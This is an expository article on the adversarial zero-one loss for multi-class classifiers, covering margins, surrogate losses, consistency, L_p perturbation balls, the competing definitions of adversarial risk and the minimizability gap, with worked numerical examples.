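# The adversarial zero-one loss for multi-class classifiers

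## Background: scores, margins, risk and surrogate losses

The adversarial zero-one loss measures the error of classifiers, which are programs that assign each input, such as an image, a label from a fixed list. The ordinary measure of error counts the examples that a classifier labels wrongly. The adversarial loss also counts an example as an error when the classifier labels it correctly but gives a wrong label to some input very close to it.

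The study of such nearby inputs began with image recognition. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that a change to an image, often too small to notice, could alter the label a neural network gave it (described in Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published a fast way to compute such changes. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Class H-Consistency Bounds*, trace the adversarial loss used in current theory to the 2014 paper and later ones, including a 2017 paper by Madry and colleagues.

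### Scores, labels and margins

A multi-class classifier usually uses a score function h, which gives a number h(x, y) for each input x and label y. The classifier predicts the label with the highest score. For example, if the scores for a photograph are 2.0 for "cat", 1.5 for "dog" and −1.0 for "fox", it predicts "cat".

Two labels can share the highest score, so the definition needs a rule for ties. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, picks the tied label that comes last in a fixed ordering, and adds that other deterministic rules would lead to similar results. Without such a rule, a function that gives every label the score 0 at every input would be wrong on every example if ties counted as errors, and never wrong if they didn't, even though it ignores its input. Under Zhong's rule, this function always predicts the last label, so it is right exactly when that label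 is the true one, as a constant guess should be. *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014) instead uses a special "don't know" label when linear scores tie.

The margin turns the comparison of scores into one number. For an input x and a label y it is the score of y minus the highest score of any other label:

ρ_h(x, y) = h(x, y) − max h(x, y′), with the maximum over all labels y′ other than y.

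In the photograph example, "cat" has margin 0.5, "dog" −0.5 and "fox" −3.0. At most one label can have a positive margin at a given input, and that label is the prediction. The classifier is right when the true label's margin is positive and wrong when it is negative, and a zero margin is a tie. Scores have no fixed scale. Multiplying them all by ten multiplies every margin by ten and changes no prediction, so a large margin does not by itself mean that the input is far from inputs with a different label.

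Many results cover only two labels, written +1 and −1. A single function f(x) then replaces the two scores. The prediction is the sign of f(x), and the margin of the true label y is y·f(x). Breaking ties now means choosing a sign for zero. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) remark in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* that this choice is unimportant but has to be made.

### Risk and the best possible prediction

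The ordinary zero-one loss is 1 if the predicted label differs from the true label and 0 if they agree. To define a classifier's error beyond one particular set of examples, theorists assume that examples (x, y) come at random from a fixed distribution, which the learner does not know. The clean risk of a classifier is its expected zero-one loss under that distribution, or equivalently the probability that it mislabels a new example.

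Even a perfect learner may be unable to bring this probability to zero, because the input may not settle the label. A blurred photograph could show a cat or a dog. Write η(y|x) for the conditional probability of label y given the input x. The conditional risk of a classifier at x is its expected loss at that one input, averaged over the labels that could go with it: the sum over y of η(y|x) times the loss when y is the true label. For the zero-one loss the sum is short. The term for the predicted label ŷ is zero and every other term is just η(y|x), so the total is the probability of all labels except the predicted one:

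conditional risk at x = 1 − η(ŷ|x).

The conditional risk is lowest when ŷ is the most probable label, where it equals 1 − max η(y|x). For example, if three labels have probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), predicting the first gives a conditional risk of 0.5, the second 0.7, and the third 0.8. Even the best possible classifier is wrong half the time at this input, so only 0.2 of the risk from predicting the second label is avoidable.

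The clean risk is the average of the conditional risk over inputs. A learner who can choose the label at each input independently can therefore minimise the conditional risk at each input separately, so the lowest possible clean risk is the average of 1 − max η(y|x). This argument does not apply directly to the adversarial loss, because the adversarial loss at x also depends on the scores at neighbouring inputs.

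In practice, a learner picks its score function from a hypothesis set H fixed in advance, so it cannot choose the scores at each input freely. A common example is the set of linear score functions, where the score of label y is w_y · x + b_y and the learner chooses the weights w_y and offsets b_y, usually within a bound on their size. Another is the set of neural networks with a single hidden layer. The largest set, H_all, contains all measurable functions, which for practical purposes means every function whose risk is defined.

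The minimal risk of H is the lowest risk that classifiers in H can reach or get arbitrarily close to. The estimation error of a classifier is its risk minus the minimal risk of H. Suppose a linear classifier has a clean risk of 0.15, the best linear classifier 0.12, and the best classifier of any kind 0.10. The estimation error is then 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.03. The approximation error, which comes from restricting the choice to linear functions, is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02. More data and better training can reduce the estimation error, but only a richer hypothesis set reduces the approximation error.

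The input-by-input argument can also fail when H is restricted. For example, H might contain only two classifiers, one that always predicts "cat" and one that always predicts "dog", under a distribution where half the inputs are certainly cats and half are certainly dogs. One of the two is right at each input, so the lowest conditional risk over H is 0 everywhere. Yet each classifier has a clean risk of 0.5, because it gives the same answer for every input.

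### Why training uses a different loss

Training usually lowers an average loss in many small steps, using the slope of the loss to choose the direction of each step. The zero-one loss is 1 when the margin of the true label is negative and 0 when it is positive, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. If the photograph above really shows a fox, raising the margin of "fox" from −3.0 to −0.5 is a large improvement, but the loss stays at 1.

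The difficulty extends beyond gradient-based methods. Bartlett and colleagues describe minimising the average zero-one loss on a sample as computationally intractable for many useful classes of functions, and they suspect the cause is that the loss is not convex. A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a search that can find no downhill step has reached a global minimum.

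The standard remedy is a surrogate loss, a function that is easier to optimise and that training minimises in place of the zero-one loss. Three surrogates matter for what follows. Each is a function of the margin t of the true label:

- The hinge loss, max{0, 1 − t}, is the loss of the support vector machine, a classical method for finding separating boundaries.
- The exponential loss, e^(−t), is the loss of AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one.
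- The ρ-margin loss, min{max{0, 1 − t/ρ}, 1}, depends on a positive constant ρ that the user chooses. This ρ is a plain number, distinct from the margin function ρ_h.

| Margin t | Zero-one | Hinge | Exponential | ρ-margin, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 7.39 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1 |
| 0 | tie rule decides | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
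| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |

As the margin increases, the hinge loss falls linearly to zero at margin 1, where it has a corner, and then stays at zero. The exponential loss is a smooth curve that is very steep for badly wrong predictions and approaches zero at large margins without reaching it. Both are convex, and both remain positive for correct predictions with a small margin. The ρ-margin loss replaces the jump in the zero-one loss with a linear decrease. It equals 1 up to margin 0, falls to 0 at margin ρ, and stays there. Because it never exceeds 1, one badly wrong example cannot dominate the average. However, it is not convex, and its slope is zero for any example with a negative margin, as with the zero-one loss.

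### Consistency

All three surrogates are upper bounds on the zero-one loss, so if the surrogate risk is zero, the clean risk is zero too. Bach (2020) warns in *Learning theory from first principles* that this is a misleading justification for surrogates unless zero risk is attainable. When labels are uncertain, the smallest surrogate risk is above zero, and it matters which classifier attains it.

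If two labels have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at x, let a be the margin of the likelier one. The conditional hinge risk, 0.7 · max{0, 1 − a} + 0.3 · max{0, 1 + a}, is lowest at a = 1, with value 0.6. The conditional exponential risk, 0.7 · e^(−a) + 0.3 · e^a, is lowest at a = ½ ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.42, with value about 0.92. The conditional ρ-margin risk is lowest at any a ≥ ρ, with value 0.3, which is also the lowest conditional zero-one risk. All these minimising margins are positive, so minimising any of the three surrogate risks predicts the likelier label.

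Consistency is the general form of this property. In Zhong's definition, a surrogate is consistent with a target loss for a hypothesis set H if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers in H that drives the surrogate estimation error to zero also drives the target estimation error to zero. For two labels and the set H_all, Bach shows that a convex function of the margin is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at margin zero with a negative slope, as the hinge and exponential losses are. Consistency describes only the limit, so it does not bound the target error of a classifier whose training stopped short of the minimum. H-consistency bounds do, through inequalities that hold for every classifier in H. Consistency for H_all also does not guarantee consistency for smaller sets. Awasthi and colleagues cite work by Long and Servedio in which, for some hypothesis sets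 and distributions, a loss that is consistent for H_all leaves the error above a positive constant while an inconsistent loss brings it to zero.

With three or more labels, a convex function of the margin can fail even on clean data. Suppose the label probabilities at x are (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), and the first label's score exceeds the other two, which are tied, by some amount a between 0 and 1. The conditional hinge risk is 0.4 · (1 − a) + 0.6 · (1 + a) = 1 + 0.2a, which increases with a. No other arrangement of the scores gives a risk below 1, so the minimum is at three equal scores. The tie rule then picks the last label, which has a conditional zero-one risk of 0.75, although picking the first would give 0.6. The ρ-margin loss avoids this defect because a lead of at least ρ for the first label gives a conditional risk of exactly 0.6, the lowest possible. Awasthi and colleagues proved that,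 with more than two labels, no convex non-increasing function of the margin has a useful H-consistency bound valid for all distributions. They also showed that summing a term for each wrong label avoids this problem with the exponential function, but not with the hinge.

Surrogates that pass still differ in how tightly their error bounds the zero-one error. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, compare the usual choices for two labels. The hinge loss has a linear guarantee, so halving the surrogate error halves the bound on the zero-one error, but its corners slow down optimisation. The exponential loss is smooth and quicker to optimise, but its bound scales with the square root of the surrogate error. Up to constants, a surrogate error of 0.01 guarantees only that the zero-one error is within 0.1 of the minimum. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* (2025) describes the ordinary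 two-label case as well studied and reports fewer results for the adversarial case, where inputs are perturbed.

### Distances between inputs

A computer stores an input as a list of numbers. For a greyscale image, these are the brightnesses of the pixels, say from 0 for black to 1 for white. Perturbing the image means adding a number v_i to each pixel i, and the size of the perturbation depends on how one combines these numbers. The L_p norm is the p-th root of the sum of |v_i|^p. Most of the literature uses one of three cases. The L_1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The L_2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The L_∞ norm, the limit as p grows, is the largest absolute change to any single pixel.

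Brightening every pixel of a 100 by 100 image by 0.01 adds a faint haze that nobody would see, and changing one pixel from black (0) to white (1) leaves a visible dot. The haze has L_1 size 100, L_2 size 1 and L_∞ size 0.01, while the dot has size 1 in all three norms. The two changes are therefore equal in L_2, but the dot is a hundred times larger in L_∞ and the haze is a hundred times larger in L_1. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric perfectly measures what people perceive as similar, and they leave the search for a better one to later work.

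The inputs whose distance from x is at most γ form the ball of radius γ around x. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls the same set a "neighbourhood". For an image with two pixels, the L_2 ball is a disc, the L_∞ ball is a square and the L_1 ball is a diamond. At the same radius, the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc fits inside the square. A classifier that gives the right label throughout an L_∞ ball therefore does so throughout the L_2 and L_1 balls of the same radius, but one that is right throughout the L_2 or L_1 ball may still mislabel a point in the L_∞ ball.

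## The definition: a margin that must hold throughout a ball

The adversarial zero-one loss applies the margin test at every point of a ball. For a score function h, an example (x, y) and a perturbation budget γ, Awasthi and colleagues define it as

ℓ_γ(h, x, y) = sup 1[ρ_h(x′, y) ≤ 0], with the supremum over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖_p ≤ γ.

The symbol 1[·] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it fails. The supremum of a set of zeros and ones is its largest element, so the loss is 1 if the true label's margin is zero or negative at even one input in the ball, and 0 if the margin is positive at all of them. The label y stays fixed as x′ varies, so the definition assumes that every input in the ball has the same correct label as its centre x. Zhong uses the same formula. The adversarial risk of h is the expected value of ℓ_γ over the data distribution.

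### Two forms of the same loss

Awasthi and colleagues also write the loss in a second way:

ℓ_γ(h, x, y) = 1[inf ρ_h(x′, y) ≤ 0], with the infimum over the same ball.

The infimum is the largest number that no margin in the ball falls below. The supremum form of the loss is 1 when the classifier errs on any input in the ball, and the infimum form expresses this condition as the lowest margin being zero or negative. A surrogate loss can use the size of this lowest margin as well as its sign. For example, if the lowest margin is 0.4, the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 0.8 has a maximum of 0.5 over the ball, although ℓ_γ is 0.

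The two forms can disagree when the infimum is 0 and no input in the ball attains it. For example, suppose inputs lie on a line and the true label's margin at x′ is |x′|, except at x′ = 0, where it is 1. The true label wins at every input, so the supremum form gives 0. But the margins near x′ = 0 come arbitrarily close to zero, so the infimum form gives 1 for every ball that contains that point. This disagreement requires a discontinuous margin, because a continuous function attains its minimum on a closed ball. The two forms therefore agree for linear score functions and the usual neural networks, which are continuous.

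H_all contains functions with such jumps, but they do not change its minimal risk. One can replace any score function with another that gives 1 to the label with the strictly highest score, if there is one, and 0 to all other labels. That label's margin is then 1, so the two forms coincide.

Awasthi and colleagues prove a short formula for the conditional adversarial risk, which follows from the infimum form. Let ŷ be the label that h predicts at x. If the infimum of ŷ's margin over the ball is positive, the loss is 0 when ŷ is the true label and 1 otherwise, so the conditional adversarial risk is 1 − η(ŷ|x), the same as the clean conditional risk. If the infimum is not positive, the loss is 1 whatever the true label is, so the conditional adversarial risk is 1. A classifier that predicts the most likely label at x but changes its prediction somewhere in the ball therefore has a higher conditional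 adversarial risk than one that predicts the least likely label throughout the ball, if that label has nonzero probability.

The expected value of ℓ_γ is defined only if the inputs with loss 1 form a measurable set, meaning one to which the distribution assigns a probability. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) shows that this can fail under the standard (Borel) definition of measurability, even when the region where the classifier predicts each label is Borel measurable. When inputs are lists of real numbers, using the larger collection of Lebesgue measurable sets solves the problem. Pydi and Jog say that ignoring the issue may be harmless in applied research but has led to incorrect proofs in theoretical work.

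### Ties at zero margin

The adversarial loss counts every tie for the top score as an error, because its condition is ρ_h ≤ 0 rather than ρ_h < 0. The ordinary zero-one loss may not, since a tie rule can pick the true label. This difference remains at γ = 0, when the ball contains only x. For example, with three equally common labels, the function that scores every label 0 has a clean risk of 2/3, because the tie rule makes it always predict the same label, but its adversarial risk at γ = 0 is 1.

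For most classifiers, an exact tie at a random input has probability zero, so the two risks agree at γ = 0. Some papers make them agree by definition. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) do this for two labels by counting y·f(x) ≤ 0 as an error in both the ordinary and the adversarial case.

### Linear score functions: an exact formula

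For most classifiers nobody can write down the worst margin in a ball, but for linear score functions a few lines of algebra are enough. With scores w_y · x + b_y, the gap between the true label y and another label y′ at x is

(w_y − w_y′) · x + b_y − b_y′.

Adding a perturbation v to x changes this gap by (w_y − w_y′) · v. By Hölder's inequality, the change is at most ‖w_y − w_y′‖_q · ‖v‖_p in absolute value, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and for any given ‖v‖_p, some v attains this bound. The lowest gap in the ball is therefore the gap at x minus γ‖w_y − w_y′‖_q.

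The q-norm here is the dual of the p-norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines the dual norm of a vector as its largest absolute dot product with any vector of norm at most 1. The dual of L_∞ is L_1, the dual of L_1 is L_∞, and L_2 is its own dual. The dual norm appears because the adversary chooses the perturbation that lowers the gap most. Under L_∞, each coordinate may move by γ, so the adversary moves every coordinate in the direction that lowers the gap, and the absolute weight differences add up. Under L_1, it puts the whole perturbation on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight difference. Under L_2, it moves directly against the vector of weight differences.

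The margin is the smallest gap over all the other labels, and the adversary needs only one of them to catch up. So the loss is 0 exactly when, for every label y′ other than y,

(w_y − w_y′) · x + b_y − b_y′ > γ‖w_y − w_y′‖_q.

Dividing each gap by the corresponding norm gives the distance at which that label's score equals the correct label's score. The smallest of these distances is the size of the smallest perturbation that produces an error. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gives this formula for linear classifiers without offsets. With two labels, the smallest distance reduces to |w · x + b| / ‖w‖_q, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as a normalised margin.

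Suppose there are three labels with weights w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (0, 0) and w_3 = (−1, −1) and no offsets. At x = (0.4, −0.2) the scores are 0.4, 0 and −0.2. The true label is 1, which has the highest score, so the classifier is right. Label 2 is the runner-up.

| Other label | Score gap | Weight difference | Distance in L_∞ | Distance in L_2 | Distance in L_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
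| 3 | 0.6 | (2, 1) | 0.6/3 = 0.2 | 0.6/√5 ≈ 0.27 | 0.6/2 = 0.3 |

Label 3's score is further below the correct label's than the runner-up's is, but a perturbation can close the gap faster. In all three norms, label 3 ties with the correct label at a smaller radius than the runner-up, label 2, does. Under L_∞ the two radii are 0.2 and 0.4. At γ = 0.25 the adversary can move the input to (0.15, −0.45), where the scores are 0.15, 0 and 0.30 and the classifier predicts label 3. The adversarial loss at this γ is 1 under L_∞ but 0 under L_2 and L_1, where label 3 needs a larger radius to tie. So the margin at x does not determine the adversarial loss, even if we also know which label is the runner-up.

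In high dimensions the choice of norm matters much more. For an image of 10,000 pixels, for example, two labels' weights might differ by 0.01 in absolute value at every pixel, and their scores by 0.5. The weight difference then has L_1 norm 100, L_2 norm 1 and L_∞ norm 0.01. The smallest perturbation that closes the score gap has size 0.005 in L_∞, 0.5 in L_2 and 50 in L_1. The L_∞ perturbation changes each pixel by only 0.5% of the range from black to white. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes more generally that many tiny effects of single coordinates can add up to more than the classifier's margin.

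### Classifiers that are not linear

Hein and Andriushchenko note that finding the smallest harmful perturbation for a neural network is typically a non-convex problem. Their theorem gives a radius within which the prediction certainly does not change. It follows the linear argument, but replaces the weight difference with the difference between the gradients of two scores and takes the largest dual norm of that difference over a surrounding ball. The radius is exact for linear classifiers. For others it may be too small, because the steepest slope in the ball may not lie on the path to the nearest error. A smaller slope bound gives a larger guaranteed radius, and in their experiments the bounds based on slopes near the input were up to eight times smaller than those derived from the slopes of each score over the whole space.

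An attack searches the ball for a misclassified input. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2022) describes projected gradient descent as the most popular attack. This method starts at x, takes small steps that increase a surrogate loss, and moves the result back into the ball whenever it leaves. An attack that finds a misclassified input proves that the loss is 1, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the loss is 0, because a better search might succeed. The error rate under attack is therefore a lower bound on the adversarial error on the tested examples, and the share of those examples not covered by a guarantee is an upper bound.

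A perturbed image must also keep its pixel values between 0 and 1, and part of the ball around an image may lie outside this range. Hein and Andriushchenko's formulation allows for such constraints. Excluding the inputs outside the range can only shrink the set the adversary chooses from, so it can lower the loss but never raise it.

### Clean error plus boundary error

The adversarial loss contains the ordinary loss. If the classifier mislabels x, some other label scores at least as high as the true one at x. Since x lies in its own ball, ℓ_γ is 1. If the classifier labels x correctly, ℓ_γ is 1 only when the margin falls to zero or below somewhere in the ball. Taking expected values gives

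adversarial risk = clean risk + P(h is right at x, but ρ_h(x′, y) ≤ 0 for some x′ in the ball).

The last term is called the boundary risk because it counts inputs close to the boundary between the true label's region and another label's. Zhang and colleagues introduced this split for two labels, and Yang and colleagues state it for any number. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) uses the split to analyse the error of classifiers trained in high dimensions. At γ = 0, the boundary risk equals the probability of a tie that the tie rule settles in favour of the true label.

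Splitting adversarial risk into clean risk and boundary risk separates errors on the original inputs from errors that appear only under perturbation. Yang and colleagues cite work by Madry and colleagues in which attacks cut a network's accuracy from about 96 per cent to almost zero. Such a network has a clean risk of about 0.04, and nearly all of its adversarial risk is boundary risk, because it classifies most images correctly but misclassifies slightly perturbed versions of them.

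The adversarial risk never falls as γ grows, because a larger ball contains every error that a smaller one does. An example's radius is the distance from x to the nearest input where the true label fails to win, so it is 0 if the example is already wrong. For continuous score functions, the adversarial risk at budget γ is the share of examples with a radius of at most γ. For five examples with radii 0, 0.05, 0.12, 0.3 and 0.5, the average loss is 0.2 at γ = 0, 0.4 at γ = 0.1 and 0.6 at γ = 0.2.

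The risk grows faster for some classifiers than for others, so their ranking can change as the budget increases. Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the true label alternates between negative and positive on intervals whose length equals the budget, say 0.1. One classifier follows the pattern exactly, and another always predicts "positive".

| Budget γ | Exact classifier | Always "positive" |
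|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The exact classifier has nine boundaries between 0 and 1, and each adds 2γ to its adversarial risk until the strips around them meet. The constant classifier has no boundary, so its boundary risk is always 0. Above a budget of about 0.028, the constant classifier has the lower adversarial risk, even though it ignores its input and the exact classifier makes no clean errors. The ranking of two classifiers can therefore change with the budget.

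### Other definitions of an adversarial error

Pydi and Jog remark that no definition of adversarial risk has universal agreement. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the main ones by what they compare with the prediction at the perturbed input x′:

- Prediction change compares it with the classifier's own prediction at x.
- Corrupted instance compares it with the true label of x. This is the definition behind ℓ_γ.
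- Error region compares it with the true label of x′.

The definitions can give very different numbers. Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the true label is positive at 0 and above and negative below 0, and the budget is 0.2. The table compares a classifier that switches from negative to positive at 0, as the true label does, one that switches at 0.1, and one that always predicts "positive".

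| Classifier | Clean risk | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at 0 (exact) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Switches at 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Always "positive" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Measuring prediction change requires no true labels, but a classifier that ignores its input gets a perfect score. The corrupted-instance risk of the exact classifier is 0.2, because inputs near 0 can be moved across it. Pydi and Jog point out that this risk can be zero only if the two classes lie at least twice the budget apart, so the minimal adversarial risk can exceed the minimal clean risk. The error-region risk of the exact classifier is always 0, but this measure does not always give lower values than the others. For the classifier that switches at 0.1, it is the highest of the four.

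Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call the corrupted-instance definition "constant in the ball" and the error-region definition "exact in the ball", and they prefer the latter. One of their reasons comes from the parity function, which labels a string of bits by whether certain of its bits add up to an odd or an even number. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so under the corrupted-instance definition even the parity function itself has an adversarial risk of 1 once the adversary may flip a single bit. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that when the ball covers the whole input space, a constant function minimizes the corrupted-instance risk, while the true function minimizes the error-region risk.

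Evaluating the error-region definition requires the true label at inputs that are not in the data, whereas ℓ_γ needs only the label of x and the classifier's scores. The error-region definition also assumes that a true function determines the labels. Gourdeau and colleagues note that the corrupted-instance definition still applies when there is no such function and the same input can have different labels. Most consistency theory addresses this setting, where labels are described by conditional probabilities.

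If the true label is constant within the ball, x and x′ share it, so the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions are identical. Diochnos and colleagues consider a constant label plausible for images that look alike to people, although they recommend the error-region definition for general use. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) concludes that the choice of definition should depend on the learning problem, and that the corrupted-instance risk may suit problems where the classes lie well apart. Robustness can still be hard to achieve under the error-region definition. For inputs made of n random bits, Diochnos and colleagues show that an adversary can raise any classifier's error-region risk from 0.01 to 0.5 by changing about 1.17√n bits, or about 117 bits when n is 10,000.

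*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) adds a reference classifier to the definition and does not count a perturbation as adversarial if it changes the reference classifier's label. This avoids having to know the true labelling function, but the risk then depends on the choice of reference classifier. Other papers let the adversary change the whole data distribution instead of single inputs. Pydi and Jog prove that, for two labels, this gives the same quantity as the corrupted-instance risk when the adversary may move each class's probability mass by at most the budget. In that case, a classifier's adversarial risk is its worst ordinary risk over all the data distributions that such moves can produce.

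### Do L_p balls describe similarity?

A more basic objection is that L_p balls, which theorists and practitioners use to represent changes that preserve an input's meaning, do this poorly for images. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) describes L_p norms as neither necessary nor sufficient for perceptual similarity. They are not necessary because some large changes are harmless. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) mentions spatial transformations, which can look realistic despite a large pixel distance. For instance, shifting a photograph slightly to one side alters almost every pixel value near an edge.

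An L_p ball is not sufficient to separate harmless changes from harmful ones, because two changes of the same size can have opposite effects on an image's meaning. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions* shows a photograph of a rose hip under two perturbations of equal L_∞ size, only one of which leaves the picture recognisable. A ball large enough to include the harmless perturbation also includes the harmful one, so a classifier that is constant on the ball must predict "rose hip" for an image that no longer shows one. A smaller ball avoids this but excludes the harmless perturbation. The paper concludes that perfect accuracy under an L_p budget may be neither achievable nor desirable.

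The problem may already arise at budgets in common use. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examined attacks on small CIFAR-100 photographs with an L_∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the perturbations that fooled the model also changed what people saw. Human observers overwhelmingly classified one altered house as a road, as the model did, and consistently took an altered sea for a mountain. These observations are preliminary and come from selected images, so they do not show how often this happens. When it does, ℓ_γ records an error for a classifier that agrees with human observers.

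Researchers have tried to measure similarity with neural networks trained on images, but *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions* points out that these measures are themselves open to attack. Zhang and colleagues justify bounded perturbations on the grounds that imperceptible similarity is hard to define in a workable way.

Part of the theory does not depend on the choice of ball. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) replace the ball with an arbitrary perturbation map U, where U(x) is the set of inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. The loss is 1 if the classifier mislabels any member of U(x). They name the L_∞ ball as a standard choice for images, but their bounds on the number of examples a learner needs, which cover two labels, hold for every map. The risk still splits into clean and boundary risk if U(x) contains x, and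 it still cannot fall when the sets grow. However, the dual-norm formula for linear classifiers relies on L_p balls.

This generality only partly answers the objection. A theorem that holds for every U also holds for any map that matches human perception, but it does not help us specify such a map. And if U is badly chosen, so that U(x) contains an input whose true label differs from that of x, the loss still counts the correct prediction on that input as an error.

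## Exact calculation: the minimal adversarial risk against the clean one

The adversarial loss at one input also depends on the scores at neighbouring inputs, so the minimal adversarial risk can exceed the average of the lowest conditional risks. For some distributions, a short calculation gives the exact difference.

### The lowest conditional risk at one input

Say that H can hold a label y at x if some score function in H gives y a margin above some positive constant throughout the ball around x. As the previous section showed, such a function has conditional adversarial risk 1 − η(y|x), and a function that holds no label has risk 1. The best choice is therefore the most probable label that H can hold, which is the formula Awasthi and colleagues prove:

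lowest conditional adversarial risk at x = 1 − max η(y|x), with the maximum over the labels that H can hold at x.

If no function in H can hold a label at x, the value is 1. The clean formula is the same except that the maximum runs over all labels that some function in H predicts at x. A function that holds a label at x also predicts it there, so the adversarial value is never below the clean one.

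The minimal conditional adversarial risk can exceed the clean one for linear scores w_y · x without offsets, because all labels tie at 0 at the origin. Suppose three labels have probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) at some x other than the origin. If the ball of radius γ around x contains the origin, no classifier in H predicts one label without ties throughout the ball, so the minimal adversarial risk is 1, while the minimal clean risk is 0.5. If the ball doesn't contain the origin, H contains a classifier that predicts any chosen label throughout it. Giving that label a nonzero weight vector w with w · x = ‖w‖_q‖x‖_p, and the other labels zero weights, keeps the margin at or above ‖w‖_q(‖x‖_p − γ), which is positive. Both minimal risks are then 0.5.

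A hypothesis set may also have classifiers that predict some labels throughout the ball around x, but none that do so for other labels. Suppose H consists of two classifiers, one that always predicts "cat" and one that predicts "dog" at x but "cat" at a nearby input in the ball. If "dog" has probability 0.7 at x and "cat" has probability 0.3, the lowest clean conditional risk is 0.3 and the lowest adversarial one is 0.7.

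Offsets remove the problem at the origin. With zero weights and a larger offset for label y than for the other labels, a linear score function predicts y everywhere with a constant positive margin. H_all and the set of one-hidden-layer networks with offsets also contain such a function for every y. The lowest conditional adversarial risk for all three sets is therefore 1 − max η(y|x), which equals the lowest clean conditional risk.

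The equality holds at every x and for every budget, so considering each input separately shows no increase in risk from requiring robustness. But the best function at x may be a constant that predicts "cat", while the best at a neighbouring input may be a constant that predicts "dog". If the balls around the two inputs overlap, no single function can predict "cat" on all of one ball and "dog" on all of the other.

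### The minimizability gap

The minimizability gap measures what is lost by having to use one function for all inputs. Awasthi and colleagues define it, for a loss ℓ and a hypothesis set H, as

M(ℓ, H) = minimal risk within H − average over x of the lowest conditional risk at x.

The gap is never negative, because every function's risk is an average of conditional risks, each of which is at least the lowest possible. For the ordinary zero-one loss and H_all, the gap is 0. In the earlier example with only two classifiers, "always cat" and "always dog", it is 0.5.

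For the adversarial loss and H_all, the identity with the cost of robustness follows in two steps. The lowest conditional adversarial risk equals the lowest clean one at every x, so its average over x is the minimal clean risk. Subtracting this average from the minimal adversarial risk gives

M(ℓ_γ, H_all) = minimal adversarial risk − minimal clean risk.

The first step requires only that H can hold every label at every input. Linear functions with offsets meet this condition, so their gap is their minimal adversarial risk minus the minimal clean risk of H_all. Suppose the minimal clean risk is 0.12 for linear classifiers and 0.10 for all classifiers, and the minimal adversarial risk for linear classifiers is 0.20. The gap is then 0.10, of which 0.08 is the increase from clean to adversarial risk for linear functions and 0.02 is the approximation error. The gap depends only on the distribution,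 the loss and H, so training cannot reduce it, which is why it is a separate term in H-consistency bounds.

### Two intervals that touch

Suppose labels 0 and 1 are equally likely, inputs with label 0 are uniform on [0, 1], and inputs with label 1 are uniform on [1, 2]. A classifier that predicts label 0 for inputs below 1 and label 1 for inputs above 1 makes no clean errors, so the minimal clean risk is 0.

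Under a budget γ of at most 1/2, this classifier is wrong on the inputs within γ of 1. These inputs form an interval of length 2γ, and the data has density 1/2, so the adversarial risk is γ.

No classifier has adversarial risk below γ. Pair each x in [1 − 2γ, 1], which has label 0, with x + 2γ, which lies in [1, 1 + 2γ] and has label 1. The balls around these two points both contain the midpoint x + γ. The margins of labels 0 and 1 can't both be positive there, so at least one of the two examples has loss 1. Integrating over x, which ranges over an interval of length 2γ with density 1/2, gives a risk of at least γ. The condition on γ ensures that 1 − 2γ ≥ 0, which the pairing requires.

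The minimal adversarial risk and the minimizability gap are therefore both exactly γ. At γ = 0.1, for example, every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 0.1, although the lowest conditional adversarial risk is 0 at every input except possibly the point 1. Above γ = 1/2, the minimal risk stays at 1/2, because a constant classifier has adversarial risk 1/2 at any budget.

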